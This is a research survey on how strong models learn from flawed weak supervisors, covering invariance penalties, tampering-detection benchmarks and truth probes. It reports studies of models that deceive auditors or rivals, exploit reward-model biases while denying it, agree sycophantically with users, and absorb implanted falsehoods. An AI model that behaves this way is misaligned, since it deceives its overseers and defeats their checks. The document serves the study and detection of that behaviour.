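| Labels | Accuracy of the student |
|---|---|
| From a supervisor that sees only some of the student's features | Not much better than the supervisor |
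| Correct labels with random flips, as accurate as that supervisor | Much better than the labels |
| From a supervisor with 300 of the features, plus random flips | Close to the supervisor without the flips |

In the first case, the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly, so every error was predictable. In the last case, the student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

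The random flips here correspond to quirks that balance out across supervisors, and the systematic errors correspond to errors the supervisors share. The student therefore ended up close to the equivalent of the shared-belief simulator, and the training loss did not penalize this.

Another test kept the number of wrong labels fixed and changed only which questions had them. When the wrong labels were on the longest questions, students learned the errors much faster than they learned those of a real weak model. Accuracy often kept improving throughout training when the wrong labels were on random questions.

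In the most extreme test, every question included a sentence that gave the weak model's verdict and asked what the student thought. The student could imitate its supervisor by repeating the verdict. The average recovered gap fell from around 20% to 0.2%, or from around 80% to 4.6% with the extra confidence term. This is a stronger version of the hospital stamp on the scans, because the input reveals the label itself rather than just the labeller. An invariance penalty would again not penalize the imitation.

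The language results are open to doubt because the students may have seen similar tasks with human answers in pretraining. Burns and colleagues therefore also tried image models pretrained without labels. A student trained by a supervisor with 56.6% accuracy reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%. Evidently a student can surpass its supervisor without having seen labelled examples of the task before.

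### Confident errors where the supervisor is unsure

Students also make errors that they can't have copied from their supervisors. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, looked for cases in which the student is confidently wrong and the supervisor is unsure. They used pairs of chatbot replies in which human annotators had preferred one reply to the other. A model's confidence score runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the probability the model gives the preferred reply relative to the other. They call a student error a blind-spot error if the student's score is below 0.25 and the supervisor's is between 0.25 and 0.75.

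The experiments covered two datasets and four combinations of training methods, since supervisor and student could each learn by imitating preferred replies or by reinforcement learning. Across these eight settings, blind-spot errors made up between 0.2% and 45.7% of the student's errors. The share was highest when both models learned by reinforcement learning on one dataset. The same combination gave 7.3% on the other dataset, so the choice of training method alone doesn't explain the problem.

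The spread of the student's confidence scores was strongly correlated with the share of blind-spot errors (rank correlation 0.93). Part of this correlation follows from how the errors are defined, because a student whose scores all stay near 0.5 can't make a confident error. Osooli and colleagues call the correlations exploratory and don't test a remedy. They also call blind-spot errors "deception", but one can't tell from a confidence score whether a model is trying to deceive anyone.

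An invariance penalty is unlikely to help with these errors, which are neither quirks nor shared errors because the supervisor has no firm opinion to copy. If three supervisors are unsure about the same cases and label them roughly at random, a student that is confidently wrong on those cases disagrees with each supervisor about half the time. Its losses are then roughly equal, and the penalty is close to zero.

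### Learning which weak model to trust

Jeon and colleagues studied supervisors who have to label unfamiliar material, such as a radiologist reading scans from a new machine. In one test, a weak image model labelled pictures corrupted in 19 ways that it had not seen in training. For 11 of the 19, the student was less accurate than its supervisor.

Their method, RAVEN, is the one described earlier, which learns how to weight a mixture of several weak models' labels. With the student held fixed, the loss is a weighted sum:

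$$L=\sum_i \theta_i\,C_i,\qquad C_i=-\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_k f_i(x)_k\,\log s(x)_k\Big]$$

Here θ<sub>*i*</sub> is the weight on weak model *i*, and the weights add up to 1. *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*)<sub>*k*</sub> and *s*(*x*)<sub>*k*</sub> are the probabilities that weak model *i* and the student assign to answer *k*. *C<sub>i</sub>* is low when the student assigns high probability to weak model *i*'s answers. Training alternates between moving the student towards the mixture and moving weight towards the weak models with low *C<sub>i</sub>*.

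Neither step uses a true label. The weights measure agreement with the student, which is a good guide to accuracy only if the student already tends to be right. To explain why the best weak model usually wins, Jeon and colleagues assume that the weak models' combined answer mostly matches the best model's answer.

The main image experiments used wildlife photographs, tissue images and satellite images. The weak models averaged 45.6% accuracy, and the students averaged:

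| Source of the student's labels | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One weak model | 46.8% |
| Three weak models with equal weights | 49.7% |
| The best weak model, chosen with an answer key | 51.7% |
| Three weak models with learned weights | 52.0% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% |

Learning the weights worked about as well as knowing in advance which weak model was best. Jeon and colleagues report a 55% improvement over equal weights, meaning that the share of the gap recovered rose from 10.4% to 16.1%. The gain was larger in one test on product reviews from new reviewers, where learned weights raised accuracy from 67.6% to 70.2%, close to the ceiling of 70.8%.

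The weights sometimes favoured a weak model other than the best one. On the two image datasets where this happened, the weak models' accuracies had a standard deviation of 8.4 points in those runs, compared with 5.2 points in runs where the weights favoured the best model. The method was therefore less reliable when the weak models differed more in accuracy, which made choosing the best one more important.

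No choice of weights corrects an error that all the weak models share. RAVEN's starting phase uses only questions on which the weak models agree, so shared errors make up a larger share of its labels than they would if it used every question. In the original 1,000-question example, the supervisors agree on 820 questions and are right on 700 of them, or 85%. A majority vote over all 1,000 is right on 88%, because it also includes the questions on which one supervisor is wrong and the other two outvote it.

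When only two of the three supervisors share an error, weight moves towards supervisor 3, the most accurate one, if the student answers the 60 disputed questions correctly after the starting phase. But if the student repeats the error shared by supervisors 1 and 2, it disagrees with each of them on 6% of questions and with supervisor 3 on 12%, so weight moves away from supervisor 3.

The image experiments can't show how often this happens. In most of them, the weak models differed only in their random seeds, so they may have shared many errors. Overall accuracy doesn't show how much of the remaining 29-point gap comes from shared errors.

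*DC-W2S* treats agreement as a sign of reliability more directly. Its task is to judge individual steps in reasoning about biology, and its supervisors are language-model judges and automatic estimates of whether a step leads to the right final answer. One reliability score is 1 minus the variance of the supervisors' yes/no labels, so a unanimous mistake gets the highest possible score. A second score averages the first over the 20 most similar steps, so it will also be high if the supervisors share a mistake about a whole topic. The paper's theoretical guarantee assumes that these signals yield the true probability that a label is right, which would not hold for shared errors. The supervisors do have access to the correct final answers, which gives them some information beyond their own judgement.

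### An invariance penalty on language data

*IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021) is the closest test of the penalty itself. It compares IRMv1 with pooled training on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models can often do this task using shortcuts. For example, a second sentence that contains a negation often contradicts the first, so a model can guess the label from the second sentence alone.

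In each experiment, a shortcut was more reliable in one training environment than in the other. The table shows results on test examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The first three rows show accuracy and the last shows an F1 score, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Data and shortcut | Pooled training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of letters, planted shortcut | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Real sentences, planted marker | 79.2 | 83.5 |
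| Real sentences, clues in the second sentence | 62.6 | 65.1 |
| Real sentences, words in common | 62.7 | 64.1 |

IRM worked perfectly on the toy example, but its gains on real sentences were small. In the planted-marker experiment, a model trained without any markers scored 88.9%, so IRM recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the marker. For words in common, IRM's gain of 1.4 points was smaller than the variation between random seeds. On examples without clues in the second sentence, IRM was less accurate than pooled training (82.6% versus 84.5%).

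The gains were small partly because pooled training didn't rely completely on the shortcut. In the toy example, the shortcut was right 85% of the time, while label noise limited the proper method to 75%. With real sentences and planted markers, the marker was right 80% of the time, but a model could reach about 90% by reading the sentences.

Dranker and colleagues find that IRM tends to beat pooled training when the shortcut appears in many examples, the shortcut is strongly related to the label, and there is plenty of data. In their two natural datasets, the shortcut appeared in 82% and 52% of training examples, and IRM did worse when the shortcut appeared in fewer. With smaller training sets, pooled training was better on both natural shortcuts, and some IRM runs fell to near-chance accuracy.

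This isn't encouraging when supervisors' quirks are rare. In the 1,000-question example, each supervisor's quirks affect 6% of questions, or 18% for all three together. The natural-language experiments used about 305,000 and 245,000 training examples, and three doctors are unlikely to read that many scans.

The comparison is limited because these environments differed in their inputs, not in who labelled them. The shortcut whose reliability varied between environments is like a supervisor's quirk. A shortcut that was equally reliable in both would have been like an error that supervisors share, and IRM would not have discouraged the model from using it. The human labels may also have lowered the scores, since annotators agreed with each other much less often on examples where clues in the second sentence were misleading.

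IRM did no better than pooled training on one outside benchmark designed to expose shortcuts, and did worse on another. So a penalty that reduces reliance on the shortcuts that vary in training may not reduce reliance on other shortcuts.

### Sensors that are all fooled

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets in which several measurements can be wrong together. The simplest consists of short Python programs based on the SmartVault story. A vault starts with a diamond in it, and then a protector and a robber run code that changes the vault. Three sensors report the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

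In one program, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard. The protector has already rewritten the functions that report the shine and the description, so all three sensors indicate a diamond that isn't there.

The training data include 5,000 trusted programs, whose simple code never fools the sensors, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 10% fool all three sensors. In another 15%, the sensors disagree, with the six possible patterns of disagreement equally common.

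Roger and colleagues did not try an invariance penalty, but these proportions are enough to work out how such a penalty would apply to three students on the untrusted programs. The table assumes that the diamond is gone whenever the sensors disagree, which is almost always the case.

| Student | Disagreement with each sensor | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful predictor | 17.5% | 100% |
| Reports a diamond if all three sensors do | 7.5% | 90% |
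| Reports a diamond if at least two sensors do | 5% | 82.5% |

Each student's loss is the same on all three sensors, so the variance penalty is zero for every student, leaving the ordinary loss to rank them, which it does in exactly the wrong order. Requiring all three sensors works better than a majority vote here because tampering almost always hides a theft, but a penalty that treats the sensors symmetrically can't reflect that.

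Roger and colleagues instead tested methods that look inside the model. They first trained a language model to predict the sensor readings. On the diamond programs, it ranked a positive reading above a negative one 97% of the time. They then searched for a classifier that separates programs with a real diamond from those that fool every sensor.

One method trains a small classifier on the model's internal activations to recognize programs on which the sensors disagree. Disagreement means something like tampering happened and only partly worked. The hope is that the classifier will also react when the tampering works completely. The method uses disagreement to help detect shared errors, whereas an invariance penalty treats it as variation to remove.

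A second method takes programs with three positive readings and trains a classifier to distinguish the trusted ones from the untrusted ones. It relies on programs that tamper successfully looking stranger than ordinary untrusted programs that leave the diamond in place. A third method removes the activations' information about whether all the sensors are positive, then trains a classifier on the trusted programs.

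Four techniques beat simple fine-tuning on the diamond programs, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a classifier trained on the true answers. Another dataset contains stories about an AI that has to make a profit and may deceive an auditor. Simple fine-tuning did little there or pointed in the wrong direction. Looking for signs of partial tampering worked best on these stories, though it was far from perfect, and it also did best on an artificial text-editing task. No technique made much progress on the fourth dataset, where the task is to judge whether a function is correct and the measurements are its test results.

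These results show that a model can contain information that helps expose errors shared by all its supervisors. They don't show that the methods would catch tampering by a capable AI, because the researchers wrote the tampering code for the diamond programs and the datasets were fixed in advance. Partial failures may also be missing, as in the text-editing and function datasets, where failed tampering attempts leave no strong evidence. The textbook mistake about the rare cancer similarly misleads all three doctors every time, so it never produces a disagreement to learn from.

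### Telling the student who is judging

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* takes an approach nearly opposite to invariance. Each training prompt describes the evaluator that gives the feedback, and after training the developer replaces this description with one of an ideal evaluator.

The first experiment concerned political bias. Three copies of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters were trained on responses written from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. One copy was trained on the responses alone, one with the correct viewpoint label in each prompt, and one with the labels shuffled. The label at test time was "UNBIASED", which had not appeared in training. Another language model then judged whether each copy responded equally well to requests from opposite political sides.

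Correct descriptions raised the even-handedness score from 49.8% to 64.8%. Shuffled descriptions gave 49.4%, so the gain came from the content of the correct descriptions, not just from the extra text. But the original model, with no extra training, scored 82.0% with the same instruction to be unbiased, though it also refused more requests. Conditioning therefore prevented just under half of the damage from the slanted data. The judge and the model that wrote the training responses came from the same family, which may have influenced the scores.

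In the second experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. If the answer was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for rejecting it and *s* for accepting it, where *s* is the evaluator's suggestibility. During training, *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt included its value. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator with no suggestibility.

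Across nine runs with different random seeds, average false agreement fell from 47.9% without descriptions to 21.6% with them, and average accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. In six runs, the model learned to respond strongly to the description. In the other three, it remained sycophantic.

This experiment tests a flaw that varies between evaluators. When *s* was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned more reward than accepting it. Training included many such cases, so the model only had to continue the same behaviour at *s* = 0. If *s* had been above 1 for every training evaluator, accepting wrong answers would have earned more under every description.

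In theory, an invariance penalty could do better in that harder case, provided the model can't see who is judging. Suppose three evaluators reward accepting a wrong answer with 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5, and all reward rejecting it with 1. Accepting earns more on average, but its reward has a variance of about 0.027. If we subtract β times the variance from the average reward, then for β above 5.6 the model does best by accepting a fraction 5.6/β of the wrong answers, which is 10% at β = 56. The penalty works here because the evaluators share the same bias but differ in its strength. If all three rewarded accepting a wrong answer with 1.3, the variance would be zero and no penalty would help. Under the experiment's actual rewards, a very strong penalty would also do harm, because suggestible evaluators give higher rewards for accepting *right* answers too, so the penalty would discourage accepting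 those as well.

Conditioning might also help when the shared error is equally strong in every evaluator. Suppose each scan's label comes with a note that the doctor who wrote it learned from a certain textbook. After training, the developer asks the student how a doctor who had seen the biopsy would label the scan. The student was never rewarded in training for calling the rare cancer a tumour, but if it knows about the cancer from pretraining, the new description might prompt it to use that knowledge.

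Changing the description of the labeller after training might also fail, as in the Alignment Research Center's counterexample, where the student treats an unfamiliar tag as a clerical error. A specific description, like targeted biopsies, requires somebody to suspect that the textbook is wrong. A general one, such as "an ideal doctor", relies on the student to work out where the real doctors go wrong. An invariance penalty rules out this approach because it works properly only when the student can't tell who is labelling, so there is no description to change after training.

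## Evidence from inside the model

A student's internal workings might show whether it follows the truth or a shared belief, even if its answers can't. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and in each layer it represents every word or word fragment as a list of thousands of numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number by a weight, add up the results and treat a high total as "true". Researchers fit the weights on statements labelled true or false and leave the model unchanged.

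A shared-belief simulator that answers "no tumour" on the rare cancer may first have detected the tumour and then predicted what the doctors would write. If so, a probe could recover the diagnosis that the simulator left out. But the probe needs training labels too, and if they come from the doctors, the shift argument applies to the probe as well as the student. Any advantage the probe has then depends on the model storing the truth in a form that a simple classifier can learn more easily than it can learn the doctors' belief.

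Most of the studies below measure probe performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and follows a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, and he decides whether one sentence contradicts another by looking for words such as "not" and "never". Each quirky model therefore simulates the supervisor named in the prompt.

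Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. On Alice's prompts the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could have learned to track either. On Bob's prompts the probes mostly tracked the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, they trained the probes on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method then reached an AUROC of 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between 0.53, for a probe trained on Bob's answers, and 0.87, for one trained and tested on Alice's.

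Probes worked most reliably in the middle layers, while in later layers some of them tracked the model's upcoming output instead.

This experiment tests quirks, because Alice never makes Bob's mistakes. The models learned her correct answers to the same kinds of question, and the researchers could use those answers as trusted labels for the probe. A test of shared errors would require having Alice follow Bob's rule on some questions and training the probe on her wrong labels as well. A probe might still recover the truth about addition, which appeared in the models' pretraining data, but these results don't show that it would.

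Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that flags unusual patterns in the probes' outputs. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, without having seen any of Bob's examples. The detector works because the model processes Bob's questions differently. A shared-belief simulator might process every question the same way, whether or not the shared belief is right.

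Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the supervisors, as long as its errors differ from theirs. It then plays much the same role as the second camera in the vault.

### Invariance to wording

EleutherAI, an AI research group, built an invariance penalty into a probe. Its method, VINC-S, uses pairs made up of a statement and its negation, along with several paraphrases of each. It looks for the list of weights **w**, of length 1, that maximizes

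$$\mathbf{w}^{T}\left(\alpha A_{\text{var}}+\beta A_{\text{inv}}+\gamma A_{\text{neg}}+\sigma A_{\text{sup}}\right)\mathbf{w}$$

Each matrix *A* rewards one property of the probe's scores, and the Greek letters set how much each property counts:

- *A*<sub>var</sub> rewards scores that vary widely between statements, so that the probe doesn't rate everything alike.
- *A*<sub>inv</sub> rewards similar scores for paraphrases of the same statement.
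- *A*<sub>neg</sub> rewards a low score for the negation when the statement itself scores high.
- *A*<sub>sup</sub> rewards a large difference between the average scores of true and false statements in a labelled set.

The paraphrase term subtracts the variance of the scores within each group of paraphrases. V-REx has a similar penalty but uses the variance of losses across environments. The best **w** is the leading eigenvector of the combined matrix, so it can be computed directly.

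The group tested VINC-S on the quirky models, training on Alice's easy questions and testing on Bob's hard ones. Averaged over all layers, the best settings had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for a probe that used only the labelled examples and 0.611 for one that used only variance and negation. All the best settings left out the negation term. The team calls the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful" and says that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful". It notes that Burns and colleagues found it unhelpful in weak-to-strong training, but thinks it is worth another look with more capable models.

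Even if the method had worked well, it would have tested only invariance to wording, which is a weaker requirement than invariance to the supervisor. Doctor A mistakes an old scar for a tumour however we phrase the question, so a probe for Doctor A's opinion passes the paraphrase test but fails a test across doctors. A probe for the belief that all three doctors share passes both tests.

### Consistency is not unique to knowledge

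VINC-S grew out of contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from 2022 that fits a probe without labels. CCS relies on the fact that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. For each question *i*, let *x<sub>i</sub>*<sup>+</sup> be the question followed by "yes" and *x<sub>i</sub>*<sup>−</sup> the question followed by "no". The probe's output *p* should minimize

$$\sum_i\Big(\big[p(x_i^+)-(1-p(x_i^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big)$$

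The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to both.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that every yes/no property of the questions meets these requirements perfectly. Such a property *h* is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, and the probe can output *h* for "yes" and 1 − *h* for "no". The first term is then [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0, and the second is zero because either *h* or 1 − *h* is zero. The property could be the truth, Doctor A's opinion or whether the question has an even number of letters. Which one CCS finds depends on which is prominent in the activations.

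The experiments support this. In one, the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance (50%), and many of them sorted the prompts by the added word instead. In another, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave a randomly chosen verdict as her opinion of the review. CCS and two other label-free methods then predicted Alice's verdict instead of the review's sentiment. A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments, so the correct answer could still be recovered from the activations.

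In a subtler test, the prompt gave examples of Alice's classifications instead of stating her verdict. She classified texts correctly except those about companies, which she got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, although they differed from the rest only in their random starting values. The other two methods mostly gave the right answer.

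Farquhar and colleagues caution that these probes may not represent anyone's beliefs. When the prompt states Alice's verdict, for example, a probe could succeed just by checking whether two words in the prompt match. But they expect more sophisticated methods to have the same problem. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Such beliefs are largely consistent too, so adding more consistency requirements won't rule them out.

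Invariance across supervisors is also a property that the truth can share with other things. It is more selective than negation consistency, because it excludes opinions that only one supervisor holds. But if every other supervisor copies Alice, her opinion is invariant too. If invariance narrowed the candidates down to the truth and the shared opinion, one trusted label on a question where they differ would be enough to show which was the truth. Someone would still have to find such a question, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the candidates would ever be so few.

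### Whether models group truthful sources

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) gives a more hopeful account. Pretraining text comes from many sources, none of which is right about everything. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a model can group the usually accurate sources by shared features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. They call what these sources have in common a *persona*. A model that has learned a truthful persona could answer a new question as a member of that group would, even if most text on the topic is wrong.

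Fine-tuning a language model on true answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions made it more truthful on factually unrelated questions of the same kind. People judged 58.0% of its answers truthful, up from 31.7% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the share to 6.7%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia lowered it to 15.2%. The model had evidently learned something more general than the individual facts. Some of what it learned may be superficial, since many of the questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer.

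In a more controlled experiment, they trained a small model from scratch on equations from seven invented sources. Each arithmetic operator had two possible definitions, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers chose one at random to count as true. In one version, two sources nearly always used the true definitions and a third rarely did. In the other, each of the three was right about a different pair of the four operators. The other four sources appeared with only three operators, so the model had to predict how they would use the fourth. In the first version, it predicted that a source that used the true definitions of three operators would also use the true definition of the fourth. In the second, it predicted that such a source would use the false definition, because the most similar source in the training data did.

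Because the "true" definition was chosen at random, the model can't have selected it for being true. It learned which sources agree with one another. If the two reliable sources had shared a false definition of the fourth operator, the same mechanism would have spread their mistake. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that fits what most experts in a field agree on, so the doctors' textbook could count as truthful by their definition.

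Probes recovered both the true and the false answer from the small model's activations, whichever source the equation came from. Their accuracy was at least 79% for each, compared with less than 48% for the answer to an unrelated operation. So a model can represent a correct minority view alongside a mistaken majority one.

For a truth feature to differ from a feature for what people believe, the model has to be right about something that people get wrong. It might reach the right answer from raw data, a few dissenting sources or inference. For example, a model that had seen scans together with death records could learn that the textbook's "cyst" kills people. The model must also represent that conclusion in the same way as ordinary facts, or a probe trained on ordinary facts will miss it. Finally, the probe has to track the truth feature rather than the belief feature, although the two match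 on almost every question.

### Labels that always agree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies that last requirement in a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. With allies, the true answer and the answer the game prescribes are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases cannot tell them apart. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. With rivals, the two answers are always opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the true and prescribed answers must add up to 1.

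One model learned through rewards to deceive rivals every time. On its rival cases, a probe trained on ally cases had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, while a probe trained on both kinds of case had an AUROC of 1.000. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and it may have picked up a copy of the bit from the prompt. In a different model, two probes were perfect on the ally cases but had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival cases.

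Shared errors create the same problem. In the 1,000-question example, a probe can get all 880 questions right where the truth and the shared belief agree and still get the other 120 wrong. Training it on those 120 with the supervisors' labels makes it worse, because those labels match the shared belief instead of the truth. Jayabahu could separate the two labels only because the true answers to the rival cases were available.

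### Tests with speakers who are wrong

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether probes follow the truth or the speaker. They prompted three language models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and an astronomer who puts the Earth at the centre. The table shows AUROCs for four of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model.

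| What the probe learned from | Each answer under its own prompt | Both answers under the character's prompt | Character privately holds a false belief | Only the wrong answer follows instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
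| Statements, plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the first test, true answers came from the ordinary assistant and false ones from a character, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. Putting both kinds of answer under the character's prompt removed that clue, and two of the probes in the table fell below chance. The last column suggests that many probes had partly learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions, which true answers usually do.

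The probe in the bottom row is the researchers' own. Its training data included questions for which the instructions called for the wrong answer, so the true answer was not always the obedient one. The result is an encouraging sign that known confusions can be removed, but others probably remain. On another model, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests for specific confusions, yet scored 0.171 when both answers were given under the character's prompt.

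von Klinski and colleagues used only questions that the model answers correctly when it isn't playing a character. The false beliefs therefore belonged to the characters and not to the model's usual sources, which makes them closer to quirks than to shared errors.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compared false statements that people of a past era, such as Darwin, would have accepted with false statements on similar topics that the same people would have rejected. One accepted falsehood was that light travels through an invisible ether. A probe could tell the two kinds apart with 95.2% accuracy, so the model represents what an era believed. A separate truth probe gave the accepted falsehoods an average score of −1.10, close to the −0.97 for rejected falsehoods and well below the +0.41 for truths that the era accepted.

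The two probes' weights were also almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of −0.003, where 1 would mean identical directions. This is weaker evidence than the scores, because Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that ordinary cosine similarity explains only 56% of the variation in how well probes transfer. A version that accounts for how the activations vary explains 98%.

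Modern books say the ether doesn't exist, so a probe for today's consensus would give the same result as a probe for the truth. A better test would be to train a model only on text from before 1880 and see whether a probe still classifies "the ether exists" as false.

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that present a falsehood as fact. Truth probes then often rated the implanted falsehood as true in multiple-choice questions. Prompting the model to scrutinize its beliefs lowered the ratings less for these falsehoods than for ones that came only from a prompt. The evidence is imperfect because the probes may have transferred poorly to some question formats, but it suggests that if a model absorbs an error from its training data, a truth probe may rate that error as true.

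How much the student absorbs may depend on its training. Sturgeon and colleagues use a scale on which false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning a model on a character's answers raised falsehoods popular in the character's era by only 0.05, while more thorough character training raised them by 0.12. Fine-tuning another copy on harmful advice made it broadly misaligned and raised falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28.

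Tests across subjects give mixed results. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one task often fail on another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that in some early layers, probes that are almost perfect on simple facts label almost all the negated versions incorrectly, though this problem disappears in the middle layers. But *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that probes trained on simple facts did better on a broad exam benchmark than probes trained on the benchmark itself.

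Ying and colleagues offer a way to reconcile such findings by arguing that models contain both general and subject-specific truth features, and that a probe can learn a mixture. In their tests, probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. But the probes almost completely failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. This failure matters here because such a model is doing something close to simulating a supervisor. A single probe trained on all the subjects, including these cases, worked well, but training it required labels showing when the model had given in to the user.

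### Labels that an outside reviewer could not write

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to report on its own answers. The method adds a small set of weights that stay off while the model answers and are then switched on so that an "honest persona" can review the answer. The persona learns from example reviews written by another AI model.

If someone who sees only the answer could have written those reviews, the persona can most easily learn to predict what that reviewer would write, which makes it a human simulator again. Dietz and colleagues therefore give the reviewing model information that such a reviewer wouldn't have. They run each task twice, once with neutral instructions and once with instructions designed to cause misbehaviour, such as telling the model not to upset the author of an essay. The reviewing model sees both answers and the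 instructions that produced each. Evaluator-conditioned training is also meant to keep the model from simulating the actual evaluator, but it changes the description of the evaluator instead of the information behind the labels.

One test of the method used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in its reward system and to deny doing so. The honest persona flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias and cleared 95.3% of the others. Without the extra weights, the model never reported exploiting a bias. An ordinary copy of the underlying model, which had no information about the biases, flagged only 46.1% of the answers that exploited one, so most of them were hard to detect without it. In a separate comparison on topics left out of training, the persona was 90.6% accurate and a linear probe was 81.0% accurate.

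The persona still partly relies on what an outsider could see. To estimate how much, Dietz and colleagues swapped the instructions attached to different answers. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points for a persona trained on its own model's answers and by 4.5 points for one trained on a different model's answers. The second persona could not draw on any memory of producing the answers. Dietz and colleagues attribute the 4.7-point difference to the model's knowledge of its own reasoning, but call the split approximate.

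In the doctors example, a biopsy could serve as the extra information. Training on cases with biopsies might teach the student to report what it knows about other diseases, including those for which nobody has done a biopsy. But the student can report only errors that it represents as errors. The honest persona did badly on made-up statistics unless it had trained on them directly, and Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false. A student that absorbed the textbook's mistake about the rare cancer in pretraining would likewise be unable to report it.

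## What is observed in real supervisors

Whether an invariance penalty would help in practice depends on whether the student can tell the supervisors apart and how much of their error they share. A student that can tell them apart can imitate each one without being penalized, and the penalty can remove little of the error if the supervisors share most of it. Researchers have measured both factors, mostly for other purposes.

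### Telling supervisors apart

Many language datasets come from a small group of crowdworkers who each write many examples. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, examined three such datasets. They trained a language model once on the examples alone and once with the writer's ID attached to each example. They also trained a model to guess the ID from the text, for the five most productive writers in each dataset.

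| Dataset | Writers | Accuracy without IDs | Accuracy with IDs | F1 score for recognising writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | 0.8 for the most productive writer |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | 0.76 to 0.91 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | below 0.5 |

An F1 score is close to 1 only if the model finds most of a writer's examples and rarely attributes other people's examples to that writer. The gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance, but the gains on the other two datasets are statistically significant. So training rewards a student for identifying who wrote an example, and the text often contains enough clues to do so. The gain need not come from copying mistakes, since some writers may have habits of phrasing that reveal the right answer.

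Models also did worse on writers they had not seen in training. On OpenBookQA, Geva and colleagues held out five groups of five writers, and accuracy on their examples was 12 to 23 points lower than on random examples. Results on CommonsenseQA and MNLI were mixed. To check whether some writers' questions were harder, they moved 10% to 30% of a single writer's examples into the training set. Accuracy on that writer's remaining examples hardly changed on MNLI, but it rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model had done worse on those two datasets mainly because it had not been trained on the writer's examples.

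Geva and colleagues recommend testing models on writers who contributed nothing to the training set. The same test would suit a student trained by several supervisors, because a student that has learned to imitate each of them should do worse on a new supervisor's labels. The test wouldn't reveal errors that all the supervisors share.

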